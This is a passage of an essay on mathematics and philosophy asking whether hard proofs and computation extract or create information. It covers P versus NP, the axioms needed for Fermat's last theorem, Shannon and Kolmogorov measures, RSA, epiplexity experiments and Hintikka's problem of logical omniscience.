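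In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how much harder it has to be to find a proof than to check one. The problem is to decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols in some formal system, such as the usual axioms of set theory. An algorithm can do this by trying every string of n symbols or fewer, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. With only two symbols, a string of length 1,000 can encode about 125 characters of ordinary text, yet Aaronson (2011) remarks in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before a computer finished the search for n = 1,000.

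Gödel wanted to know whether a faster method would need only about n or n² steps. If so, he wrote, machines could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. A mathematician would pick n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the question.

If we allow any fixed power of n, Gödel's question becomes what computer scientists now call P versus NP. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. Sudoku, on grids of any size, is in NP because a completed grid is easy to check against the rules. Finding a proof of at most n symbols is also in NP, if we measure time against n, because checking each step of a proof is mechanical.

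Proof search is also NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. To solve a sudoku, for example, someone could search for a proof that the grid can be completed. If the grid has a solution, writing it in and checking the rows, columns and boxes gives a short proof. If it doesn't, a consistent system cannot prove the statement. Any problem whose solutions are easy to check can be turned into a proof search in the same way. So if P and NP are different, as almost all experts believe but none has proved, no algorithm finds short proofs quickly in every case.

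P and NP classify methods that have to work on a whole range of statements, so they don't measure how hard any single theorem is. A program that only prints Wiles's proof would "find" it at once, and a mathematician with one theorem to prove might happen to find a proof quickly.

Someone has to choose n for Gödel's machine. For arithmetic and set theory, we cannot calculate from a statement alone a length within which it must have a proof if it has one at all. If we could, we could check every string of symbols up to that length, and if none was a proof, we would know that the statement was not provable. That would be a mechanical test for provability, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such test exists. So whatever formula we propose for the length, even 10 to the power 10ᴸ for a statement of L symbols, some theorems have only longer proofs.

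An algorithm can test any argument in monadic logic, which includes traditional syllogisms, and we can calculate beforehand how long the test might take. We can do the same for an unfinished multiplication. Mathematicians working on Fermat's last theorem before the 1990s could not calculate how long it would take to settle. A search for counterexamples would eventually have found one if the theorem had been false, but would have gone on forever if it was true, and they did not know whether the theorem could be proved from their axioms.

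Only one of the two classes of question has a test. That makes the classes sharply different, but it is a less convincing difference between the two conclusions. Wiles's proof removed the doubt about whether the axioms settled Fermat's question, but it did not change the relation between the axioms and the theorem.

### Does a hard proof need something new?

The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce divided deductions into two kinds. In a corollarial deduction, one only has to imagine a case in which the premises are true to see that the conclusion is true in it. In a theorematic deduction, one has to add something to the imagined case before one can see the conclusion. For example, we can prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees by adding a line that the theorem does not mention, drawn through the top corner parallel to the base. This line makes two new angles, one on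 each side of the top angle, and they equal the two angles at the base. The two new angles and the top angle together make a straight line, so they add up to 180 degrees.

In Peirce's terms, the inference about Socrates is corollarial because it needs nothing beyond what the premises mention. Fermat's last theorem is theorematic because its statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, but its proof uses a curve that Frey constructed. Hintikka's account of surface information, which grows when an argument introduces new individuals, formalizes a similar distinction.

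Peirce's distinction is real, but it groups the theorem about triangles, which many twelve-year-olds can follow, with Wiles's proof. It also depends on what has already been proved. Once somebody has used a construction to prove a general theorem, others can apply the theorem without repeating the construction, as in the closing syllogism about Frey's curve. And because some proofs need no constructions, some need one and others need thousands, deductions differ in degree as well as in kind.

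Perhaps the important novelty is in concepts, because Fermat lacked the vocabulary to state most of Wiles's proof. When Kummer's number systems turned out to lack unique factorisation, mathematicians introduced ideal divisors, which are not numbers in the system but serve some of the same purposes as prime factors. McLarty notes that philosophers and historians treat this as a major example of how mathematical concepts form. He also stresses that a proof like Ribet's relies on many earlier theorems, which mathematicians must state concisely and in a common language before they can combine them.

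Still, a definition is only an abbreviation. One can always replace "prime" with "greater than 1 and not the product of two smaller whole numbers", and in principle one can replace every defined term in a proof this way until only the original vocabulary is left. Since a definition adds no premise, it can't make anything follow that didn't follow before.

In practice, the proof may become unreadable. If each of 30 definitions uses the one before it twice, writing out the last in full takes more than 500 million copies of the first. George Boolos described a more extreme case in his 1987 paper *A Curious Inference*. His argument has five short premises. Two of them are that the number 1 has a certain property and that whenever a number has it, so does the next. The other three define a function that grows extremely fast. The conclusion is that one particular value of this function has the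 property. In first-order logic, the number of symbols in any derivation is at least the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. The value of a tower of only five twos already has almost 20,000 digits. But if we may also reason about all sets of individuals, the proof takes about a page.

Boolos's example is hard to place on either side of the debate. The long derivation contains only simple steps, which supports the view that difficulty is a matter of degree. But nobody could write it down, and the only usable proof relies on concepts that the premises do not contain. Aaronson says that quantitative gaps this large have to be treated as qualitative too, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. This seems right about what people can do, but Boolos's conclusion is a first-order consequence of his premises whether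 or not anyone could write out the derivation.

### Truths that the axioms do not contain

A difference in kind does appear when a truth does not follow from the axioms at all. In 1931 Gödel showed that such truths exist for any set of true axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that an algorithm can list. He expressed statements about proofs as statements about numbers, and used this to construct a sentence that is true exactly if the axioms do not prove it. If they did prove it, it would be false, and true axioms can't prove a falsehood. So they don't prove it, and it is true. If we add it as an axiom, the same construction gives another true sentence that the enlarged set does not prove.

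Gödel's sentence can seem contrived. Lipton's *Infinite Objects And Deep Proofs* (2011) describes a more natural example, which Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found in the 1970s. It starts from the fact that any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Ramsey's theorem generalises this to groups of any size and to more than two kinds of relationship, with the pattern guaranteed whenever there are enough people.

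Paris and Harrington number the people and add one condition: the group that shows the pattern must have more members than its lowest number. The group {1, 2, 3} meets this condition, because it has three members and its lowest number is 1, but {10, 11, 12} does not. The strengthened theorem is true and follows easily from a version of Ramsey's theorem for infinite sets, but Paris and Harrington showed that it does not follow from the usual first-order Peano axioms.

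The Peano axioms prove every individual case of the statement. For any choice of sizes, a long enough calculation finds a number of people that works, and the axioms can reproduce the calculation. They can't prove, however, that such a number exists for every choice of sizes. A person who had only the Peano axioms could therefore go on confirming cases forever, as the computers did with Fermat's exponents, but the general truth would not be implicit in anything she had.

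This conclusion depends on what we count as "following". In first-order logic, a statement follows from some axioms exactly when there is a proof of it from them. The second-order Peano axioms refer to all sets of numbers, and only the natural numbers, or an exact copy of them, satisfy these axioms. Every truth of arithmetic follows from them, in the sense that it cannot be false if they are true. But no fixed set of mechanical rules can derive all of these truths, so if we say that all of arithmetic is implicit in a few axioms, we must accept that a statement can follow from the axioms without being provable in a given system.

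### Which axioms imply Fermat's last theorem?

Fermat's last theorem might not follow from the Peano axioms. Wiles's published proof goes well beyond them. It cites work by Alexander Grothendieck and his school, who used sets so large that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, does not guarantee that they exist. Specialists always knew how to avoid these sets in the applications Wiles needed. McLarty has since shown that even Grothendieck's general tools need only finite-order arithmetic, which is far weaker than ZFC. Finite-order arithmetic allows numbers, sets of numbers, sets of sets of numbers and so on through any finite number of levels. The proofs of Fermat's last theorem mostly use only very low levels.

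So ZFC implies the theorem, and by McLarty's result finite-order arithmetic does too. Nobody knows for certain whether the Peano axioms are enough. In February 2026 the nLab, an online mathematics reference, still described whether there is a purely arithmetical proof as an open question. McLarty thinks it "overwhelmingly likely" that such a proof exists.

The obstacle is that the Peano axioms deal only with whole numbers. Whole numbers can encode fractions, polynomials and the solutions of polynomial equations, but they can only encode approximations to arbitrary real or complex numbers. McLarty thinks the work up to and including Frey's idea fits easily into this framework, and that Ribet's proof probably does too. The hard part is the theorem that elliptic curves are modular, because its usual formulation relies on complex numbers throughout. In 2011 Angus Macintyre outlined how one might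 replace each principle in the proof with a suitable approximation, and warned that spelling them all out would be a long job. McLarty reports that nobody has finished it.

We do know that the Peano axioms can't refute the theorem. If it were false, there would be a counterexample, some a, b, c and n that simple arithmetic could check. The same reasoning supports Dan Velleman's 1997 argument, reported in MathPages' *Certainty In Mathematics and Physics*, that strictly speaking, Wiles proved that if set theory is consistent, Fermat's last theorem is true. Someone who doubts that infinite sets exist can still accept this, because if there were a counterexample, set theory would prove both the theorem and its negation.

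Some logicians suspect that axioms much weaker than Peano's are enough to prove Fermat's last theorem. Elementary Function Arithmetic is a weak system that includes exponentiation but only a limited form of mathematical induction. Harvey Friedman has conjectured that it proves every theorem about finite objects in the *Annals of Mathematics*, which published Wiles's proof. McLarty knows of no clear counterexample, but Macintyre saw little evidence that such a weak system could prove Fermat's last theorem.

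The Lean proof does not settle these questions. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, but those axioms combined with Lean's built-in rules are stronger than ZFC. The list of axioms is still useful for checking whether a proof relies on an unsafe one. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's last theorem that Lean marked as correct. Lean had two ways of evaluating a certain operation on text, and they gave different answers, which produced a contradiction from which anything follows (Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The trick needed an extra axiom that lets Lean rely on its compiler. That axiom appears in Lean's list of the axioms used, and Anthropic's proof does not use it.

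Number theorists have mostly had little interest in which axioms are necessary. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced* (2019) argues that such questions are largely irrelevant to their goals, and that they value Wiles's proof for the methods it introduced. But what is implicit in someone's information depends on which axioms she accepts. If she accepts ZFC, her premises imply Fermat's last theorem, just as the premises about Socrates imply that he is mortal. If she accepts only the Peano axioms, her premises probably imply it too, but nobody yet knows for certain.

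### Several scales instead of one

When the premises imply the conclusion, easy and hard consequences differ in degree, but there is more than one scale. The order of the examples depends on whether we rank them by the length of the proof, the work of finding it or the strength of the axioms.

| Consequence | Length of proof | Finding it | Axioms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates is mortal | One step | Immediate | The two premises |
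| Euler's conjecture is false | A short calculation | A computer search, after almost 200 years | Basic arithmetic |
| Boolos's conclusion, in first-order logic | Too long to write down | Easy to see that it holds, with stronger logic | His five premises |
| Strengthened Ramsey theorem | Short, given the infinite version | Easy, given the infinite version | More than the Peano axioms |
| Fermat's last theorem | At most about 13 million lines of Lean, plus a library | More than 350 years | Finite-order arithmetic is enough, and the Peano axioms probably are |

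In a comment on Lipton's post, the mathematician Timothy Chow similarly described two of these scales, psychological difficulty and logical strength, as nearly independent. The strengthened Ramsey theorem needs stronger axioms than Fermat's last theorem probably does, but it is much easier to prove from those axioms. Showing that Wiles's proof could be carried out in Peano arithmetic would not show that Wiles could have found it by thinking only about whole numbers.

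The number of constructions or suppositions is another scale, and it too can rank proofs differently from the others. Checking Lander and Parkin's equation requires neither, only multiplication and addition. So "harder to derive" has no single meaning. The work of finding a proof usually matters most to a logically uncertain person, because she doesn't have the proof yet, while length matters most to a referee who has just received one.

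## Does computation extract information or create it?

Mathematicians worked on Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years and needed no new observations of the world. One can say that they extracted information the axioms already contained, or that they created new information. The two standard mathematical measures of information both fit the first description better.

### Entropy and the shortest program

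Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured how uncertain we are about the outcome of a random process. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, the formula that Bar-Hillel and Carnap later applied to sentences. The entropy of the process is the average over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1 / p(x))

A roll of a fair eight-sided die has an entropy of 3 bits. Suppose a computer applies a fixed procedure to the number rolled. If it squares the number, the eight rolls give eight different squares, and the entropy is still 3 bits. If it reports only whether the number is even, four rolls lead to each answer, and the entropy drops to 1 bit. No fixed procedure can raise the entropy, because each roll leads to only one answer. A long multiplication with both numbers written down involves no randomness, so the problem and its answer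 both have an entropy of zero.

A related theorem, the data processing inequality, shows that processing data cannot add information about their source. For example, a sharpened photograph contains no more information about the scene than the blurred original did, however good the sharpening program is.

Entropy applies to random processes, but in the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov and others proposed a measure for single strings of digits. A string's Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. A million zeros have a low complexity. A million random binary digits almost certainly have a high one, because there are far fewer short programs than million-digit strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand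 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

Applying a function f to a string can raise its complexity by at most a constant that depends on f. A program can first compute x and then apply f, so

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c covers the cost of joining the two parts. The first billion digits of pi therefore contain very little information in this sense, because a short program computes them in order and needs to know only where to stop. Another short program could go through all strings of symbols, check which ones are proofs from the axioms of set theory, and print every theorem. It would never finish, but the program itself would be shorter than a few pages of random letters.

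Hintikka's complaint about Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure applies here too, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that for any system of axioms, there is a limit beyond which the system cannot prove that a particular string's complexity lies, although nearly all strings have complexity above it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases.

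### Two ciphers

Neither measure takes any account of how long a computation lasts. Two ciphers show how much this leaves out.

With a one-time pad, the sender and receiver secretly agree on a random key as long as the message. Suppose the message is 1010 and the key is 0110. The sender compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, an operation called exclusive or. The result is 1100, which the receiver compares with the key in the same way to recover the message. An interceptor sees only 1100. If the key was 0110, the message was 1010, but if the key was 0011, the message was 1111. Each of the 16 possible keys gives a different message, and all keys are equally likely, so 1100 rules out none of the 16 messages, and no amount of computation can supply the missing information.

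RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. In a toy version, the receiver publishes the numbers 3233 and 17. To send the message 65, the sender raises 65 to the 17th power, divides by 3233 and sends the remainder, which is 2790. The sender can do this in five multiplications by squaring four times and then multiplying by 65, keeping just the remainder each time.

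An interceptor knows the public key, 3233 and 17, and the encrypted message, 2790. Exactly one whole number from 0 to 3232 encrypts to 2790, so what she knows determines the message. The receiver can find it because he chose 3233 as the product of 61 and 53. He calculates (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120, then finds a number, 2753, that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 17 and divided by 3120. Raising 2790 to the power 2753 and dividing by 3233 leaves a remainder of 65, which is the message.

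The interceptor can do the same once she has factored 3233, which takes a few minutes by hand. Because the number is so small, she could also encrypt every possible message until one gave 2790. If the published number has many hundreds of digits, no known method makes either approach practical on today's computers. Aaronson notes that the school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps, while the fastest known way of factoring takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the cube root of n.

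If all 16 messages are equally likely, the entropy remaining after the interceptor sees the ciphertext is 4 bits for the one-time pad and zero for RSA. The Kolmogorov complexity of the RSA message, given the public data, is also close to zero, because a short program could try all the messages in turn. By both measures the RSA interceptor already has the message, although people trust RSA because she can't read it.

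### Randomness from a short seed

A one-time pad is inconvenient because the key has to be as long as the message. Suppose two people instead share a seed of only 256 random bits and use a fixed procedure to stretch it into a pad of a million bits. The procedure can't add entropy, so the pad has at most 256 bits of entropy. Someone with unlimited computing power could try decrypting a long message with each of the 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and almost certainly only one would produce readable text. The ciphertext therefore determines the message, as it does in RSA, even though the method looks like a one-time pad.

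Computed digits can be impossible in practice to tell from random ones. A pseudorandom generator is a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage. "Negligible" means that as the seed length k grows, the advantage shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of k. In 1982 Andrew Yao gave an equivalent definition, under which no polynomial-time algorithm given the digits so far can predict the next one noticeably better than by guessing.

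Finzi and colleagues use the sorting method quicksort to explain why pseudorandom strings can replace random ones in practice. Quicksort often makes random choices. If it ran noticeably slower with pseudorandom choices than with random ones, timing it would be a fast way to tell the two apart, and by definition no fast test can do that.

John von Neumann joked in 1951 that anyone who tried to produce random digits by arithmetic was "in a state of sin". If randomness means high entropy or high Kolmogorov complexity, he was right, since a generator adds neither. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Aaronson explains that their existence would imply that P and NP are different, and might be an even stronger claim. But there are many plausible candidates, and modern cryptography depends on at least some of them working.

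### The next prime after the largest known one

When Aaronson wrote in 2011, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer project that looks for primes one less than a power of two, has since found larger ones, including 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1 in 2024, which has about 41 million digits. Call this number p. Aaronson asks why nobody can break such a record just by announcing "the first prime larger than p". There is always a prime between any number above 1 and its double, so the phrase describes exactly one prime. Yet no one would call it a known prime, even though one could write a program guaranteed to find it and say in advance the maximum number of steps it could take.

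The reason can't be that we are able to print the digits of p. Aaronson suspects that most mathematicians would readily call 2ᵏ − 1 a known prime once somebody had proved it prime, even if k were so large that no memory on Earth could hold the digits. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish p from the next prime either, because a program for the next prime is only a few lines longer than a program for p.

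Aaronson answers that the two descriptions differ in how long it takes to compute the digits from them. A known algorithm prints the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. To find the next prime after p, one can test the numbers after p one by one. Each test takes polynomial time, but nobody can prove that a prime will turn up soon enough for the whole search to take polynomial time.

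Harald Cramér conjectured that the gap between two neighbouring n-digit primes is never much more than n². Aaronson notes that if somebody proved this, "the first prime larger than p" would describe a known prime by his criterion. It would be a strange record, because nobody could yet write out the number's last digits. Finding them could mean searching a gap of more than 10¹⁵, and each test would involve a 41-million-digit number.

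### Adding the time to the bill

In the 1970s Leonid Levin modified Kolmogorov's measure by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Doubling the running time then adds as much to the total as making the program one bit longer. If the 400-digit product of two 200-digit primes is known, a program that simply contains one of the primes has a total of about 664 bits. Trial division has a short program but takes around 10²⁰⁰ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is also about 664, so its total is no lower. A method that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ steps would reduce the total to 100 bits plus the length of its program.

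In 1988 Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth, a measure separate from program length, as the time that a program of nearly the shortest possible length takes to produce it. A random string is shallow because its shortest program more or less contains the string and prints it at once. Bennett's example of a deeper object was a table of the daily positions of the moon and planets over a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and starting positions from which astronomers calculated it, but it saves its owner from recalculating the positions. On this account, computation extracts information, and depth measures how long that takes.

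Levin's measure is still low for the output of a pseudorandom generator, because the generator is a short, fast program and the seed is short too. That doesn't help someone who lacks the seed, because the measure depends on the best program that exists, whether or not anyone could find it.

In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues took a different approach and defined information relative to a chosen family of permitted predictors, called V. The V-information that data carry about a question is the number of bits by which the data reduce the average surprise of the best predictor in V. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and the question is whether they landed differently. A predictor that can look at only one coin gains nothing, because the answer is still equally likely to be yes or no. If someone else compares the coins and writes the answer on a card, the same predictor gains 1 bit from the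 card. In Shannon's sense, the pair of coins and the card both carry 1 bit about the answer. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes V-information as allowing computation to "create" information, in violation of the data processing inequality.

In *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (2016), TsviBT applies a similar idea to computations whose outputs are fixed but unknown. Let X and Y be two unrelated, difficult computations that each output 0 or 1, and let Z be 1 if their outputs differ. If we treated the outputs as independent fair coin tosses, learning Y would give no information about Z. But a reasoner with limited time who is trying to work out Z has to divide her effort between X and Y. If she learns Y, she can devote all of it to X, and TsviBT supposes that her confidence in the right answer about Z might rise from 50% to 80%. The gain depends on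 her resources, and a reasoner powerful enough to have already computed Z would gain nothing.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues argue that the classical measures can't account for programs like AlphaZero, which learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a learning procedure, and ended up with megabytes of learned numbers that encode its skill. Because a short program can state both the rules and the procedure, AlphaZero gained almost no information by Kolmogorov's measure.

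Their alternative divides the information in data into structure and noise, relative to an observer who can use at most T steps of computation. The observer describes the data in two parts. The first is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible set of data and runs within the time limit. The second is the actual data x, in a code that uses log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so that likely data get short descriptions. A more elaborate program makes the first part longer but may make the second part shorter. Let P* be the program that minimises the expected total,

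|P| + E[log₂(1 / P(X))]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E stands for the average over the possible data. The epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of the best program, and the time-bounded entropy is the expected length of the second part:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂(1 / P*(X))]

Strings of a million binary digits show how these compare with the older measures. The time limit here is polynomial.

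| Source of the string | Shannon entropy | Kolmogorov complexity | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0101... or 1010..., equally likely | 1 bit | Small | Small | Small |
| A million fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | Almost always about 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Small |
| A pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed | At most 256 bits | At most about 256 bits plus the generator | About 1,000,000 bits | Small |

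The last row formalizes the claim that computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudorandom generator stretching k bits to n bits raises the time-bounded entropy by almost n − k. In the table's example, this fixed procedure adds nearly a million bits.

However, the generator creates noise in this sense. Its output looks unpredictable to people without the seed, but anyone with the seed can work out every digit. A student who finishes a multiplication benefits in the opposite way, because she becomes more certain of the answer.

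A theorem about one-way permutations comes closer to the RSA interceptor's situation. A one-way permutation matches each input with a unique output and is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as experts believe RSA is for anyone without the factors. Finzi and colleagues show that for someone who has the output, the time-bounded entropy of an input of length n exceeds any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough. Otherwise, a fast program could guess the input too often for the function to be one-way. For someone who has the input, the time-bounded entropy of the output is at most a small constant. By this measure, the interceptor is uncertain about the message and the sender is practically certain of the ciphertext, whereas the Shannon entropy is zero in both cases.

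### Three rules for a row of cells

Neither theorem shows that a simple computation can create structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, again assuming that one-way functions exist, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic and the proof gives no specific example. Their evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments, including one with elementary cellular automata.

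An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule chooses 0 or 1 for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The experiment compared three:

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value.
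- Under rule 30, each cell copies its left-hand neighbour, but reverses the value if the cell itself or its right-hand neighbour held a 1.
- Under rule 54, each cell keeps its own value, but reverses it if at least one neighbour held a 1.

Rule 54 is Rule 30 with the roles of the cell and its left-hand neighbour swapped. Finzi and colleagues ran each rule for 48 steps from random rows of 64 cells. They then trained neural networks of the kind used in language models on 100 million tokens to predict the last row from the first. Since the first row and the rule together determine the last row, its entropy given both is zero in all three cases.

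Searching through all possible programs is impossible, so they estimated epiplexity from a neural network's training. The network's loss is its average surprise at the correct answer, in bits. The area between the loss curve and its final level gives a simple estimate of how much structure the network has absorbed. They also used a more rigorous method, which typically gives values several times smaller but ranks datasets similarly.

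The loss on rule 15 data fell quickly and then stayed level, so the data contained little structure and little noise. Rule 15 reverses each value and moves it one place to the right, so after 48 steps the original pattern has only moved 48 places to the right. The networks made no progress on rule 30, which means its data had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, like the output of a pseudorandom generator. The loss on rule 54 data kept falling slowly, and these data had the highest epiplexity of the three and a moderate amount of noise.

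The networks were given only the rows and had to discover the rule, so some of what they learned was missing information in the ordinary sense. But specifying one of the 256 rules takes only 8 bits, so most of the structure they found in rule 54 must consist of consequences of the rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to simulated market crises, points out that epiplexity can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. That should happen only if the learner also has time to run the code.

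A second experiment with rule 54 supports this. One kind of network had to predict the final row directly, while another could work through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct method worked better, and the measured epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning about gliders, small patterns that travel along the row, and about what happens when gliders collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step method suddenly became better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the short rule and was applying it about 48 times. Facts about gliders are useful only to an observer who lacks the computing power to do that. Finzi and colleagues consider such a drop unusual and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data.

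Finzi and colleagues also tested a case where the network lacked both some of the facts and their consequences. They ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, hid the first h cells of the starting row, and trained a network to predict the result. The loss settled at h bits, exactly the amount of information hidden. But the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as if the network were testing all 2ʰ ways of filling in the hidden cells. The program that generated the data didn't have to do this, because it had the whole row and erased part of it only afterwards. Based on cases like this, they conjecture, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit to how much longer the best predicting program can be than the program that generated the data.

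### What the measure is good for

Finzi and colleagues hope that networks trained on data with high epiplexity learn things they can reuse elsewhere. They trained networks on chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Shannon's total is the same in either order. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity, and after further training these networks matched the others on chess puzzles and were better at judging which side was ahead. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and later performance across five sources of text. That is a small sample, and two of the researchers also worked on the original paper.

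Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two artificial datasets to show that more learned structure doesn't always lead to better performance on a later task. One was full of repetitive patterns unrelated to that task, and the other had fewer patterns, but they were more relevant. The first dataset scored higher for total learned structure in all three runs, but the second led to better results in two of them. Li's score depends mainly on the lowest loss a network reaches. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity differently, and they had already warned that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at any particular task. The result is a good reason not to treat the amount of structure as a measure of its value, but it doesn't affect the claim that computation can create structure.

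### Facts or words?

The disagreement over whether computation extracts information or creates it is about what "information" means. Both sides can agree about all of these cases, including that exactly one message fits an RSA ciphertext, that an interceptor with today's computers can't find it, and that she would find it with unlimited computing power. Shannon's theorem that a fixed procedure never raises entropy doesn't conflict with the theorem that it can raise time-bounded entropy, because the two theorems are about different quantities. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* describes computation as creating information, but it also says that deterministic steps can make "previously inaccessible structure explicit" for a bounded observer, which describes extraction.

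Both words can mislead. "Create" suggests that the result could have been different, but everyone who decrypts 2790 correctly gets 65. "Extract" suggests that the result was within reach, like a beam in Frege's house, but when the RSA modulus is large, the plaintext is out of reach without the private key.

The choice between "extract" and "create" depends partly on an open question of fact. Shannon's and Kolmogorov's inequalities are proven, but the theorem that computation can create time-bounded entropy assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. If P equals NP, they don't exist, and that argument for "create" fails.

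Which meaning is more useful depends on what one wants to know. A company that wants its messages to stay secret for ten years needs to know what its rivals could compute in that time, so it needs a measure with a time limit. An intelligence agency deciding whether to store intercepted messages until better computers arrive needs to know whether the contents can be recovered at all, so Shannon's entropy is the right measure. The agency might one day be able to read a stored RSA message, but storing a one-time pad message is pointless unless it also hopes to get the key.

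## What does a person know who has not drawn a consequence?

The RSA interceptor has numbers that fit only one message, but nobody would say she knows what the message is. The standard model of knowledge, which Hintikka introduced in 1962, implies that she does. It treats the possibilities that a person's information leaves open as possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things might be. The person knows something if it is true in all of those worlds.

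Logical omniscience follows in three lines. Let A be anything that a person knows, and let B be any consequence of A.

1. She knows A, so A is true in every world that she has not ruled out.
2. B is a consequence of A, so B is true in every possible world where A is true.
3. Therefore B is true in every world that she has not ruled out, which means that she knows B.

The argument works however long it would take her to derive B. Logical truths are true in every possible world, so she also knows all of them before she has learned anything. The problem isn't confined to specialists. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) imagine a ball with 113 guests. Because 113 is prime, on Hintikka's model anyone who knows how many people came also knows that the number was prime, even if she has never thought about it.

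### Mersenne's mistake

The model does even worse with people who are wrong about mathematics. According to ProofWiki's *147,573,952,589,676,412,927*, Marin Mersenne mistakenly reported in 1644 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. PrimePages' *193707721* recounts that Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is not, but without finding any factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903. ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016) traces the story of how he announced them to his student Eric Temple Bell. Without saying a word, Cole worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on one board, then multiplied two numbers on another and sat down to a standing ovation:

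193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 2⁶⁷ − 1

Mersenne believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime and accepted the ordinary rules of multiplication, so his beliefs together implied a contradiction. If we write 1 beside every prime number and 0 beside every other number, his belief about 2⁶⁷ − 1 requires a 1 beside it, but Cole's multiplication requires a 0. Mersenne's beliefs therefore implied that 0 = 1, an equation he would have rejected at once.

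If we model belief in the same way as knowledge, a person believes whatever is true in every world that her beliefs leave open. There is no possible world where 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, so Mersenne's beliefs left none open. With no open world where a statement could be false, every statement counts as true in all of them, so the model implies that Mersenne believed every statement, including 0 = 1. We could instead require everyone's beliefs to leave at least one world open, but then nobody could have believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. Lucas's discovery and Cole's are also the same in this model, since both are true in every possible world.

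A common defence is that the model describes what people know implicitly, or what an ideal reasoner could infer from what they know. Hawke and colleagues offer a counterexample. Beth knows Theorem 1 because a trustworthy tutor told her. She also believes Theorem 2 because her professor, who is usually reliable, mistakenly told her it was true. After painstaking work, Beth proves that the two theorems are inconsistent. She decides that her tutor may have made a mistake and stops believing Theorem 1, so her reasoning has made her lose knowledge. Her initial information entailed that Theorem 2 is false, but it is misleading to say that she already knew this and only had to think.

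At the other extreme, we could treat what someone knows or believes as a list of sentences that need not include any of their consequences. Mersenne's list would then contain "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" but not "0 = 1". Aaronson calls this solution vacuous because it doesn't explain how or why people know things. It is also too permissive. Hawke and colleagues point out that nobody can know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that he is late. A list could contain the first sentence and omit the second. An account of knowledge has to let people miss difficult consequences without letting them miss all the obvious ones.

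### Ignorance about words

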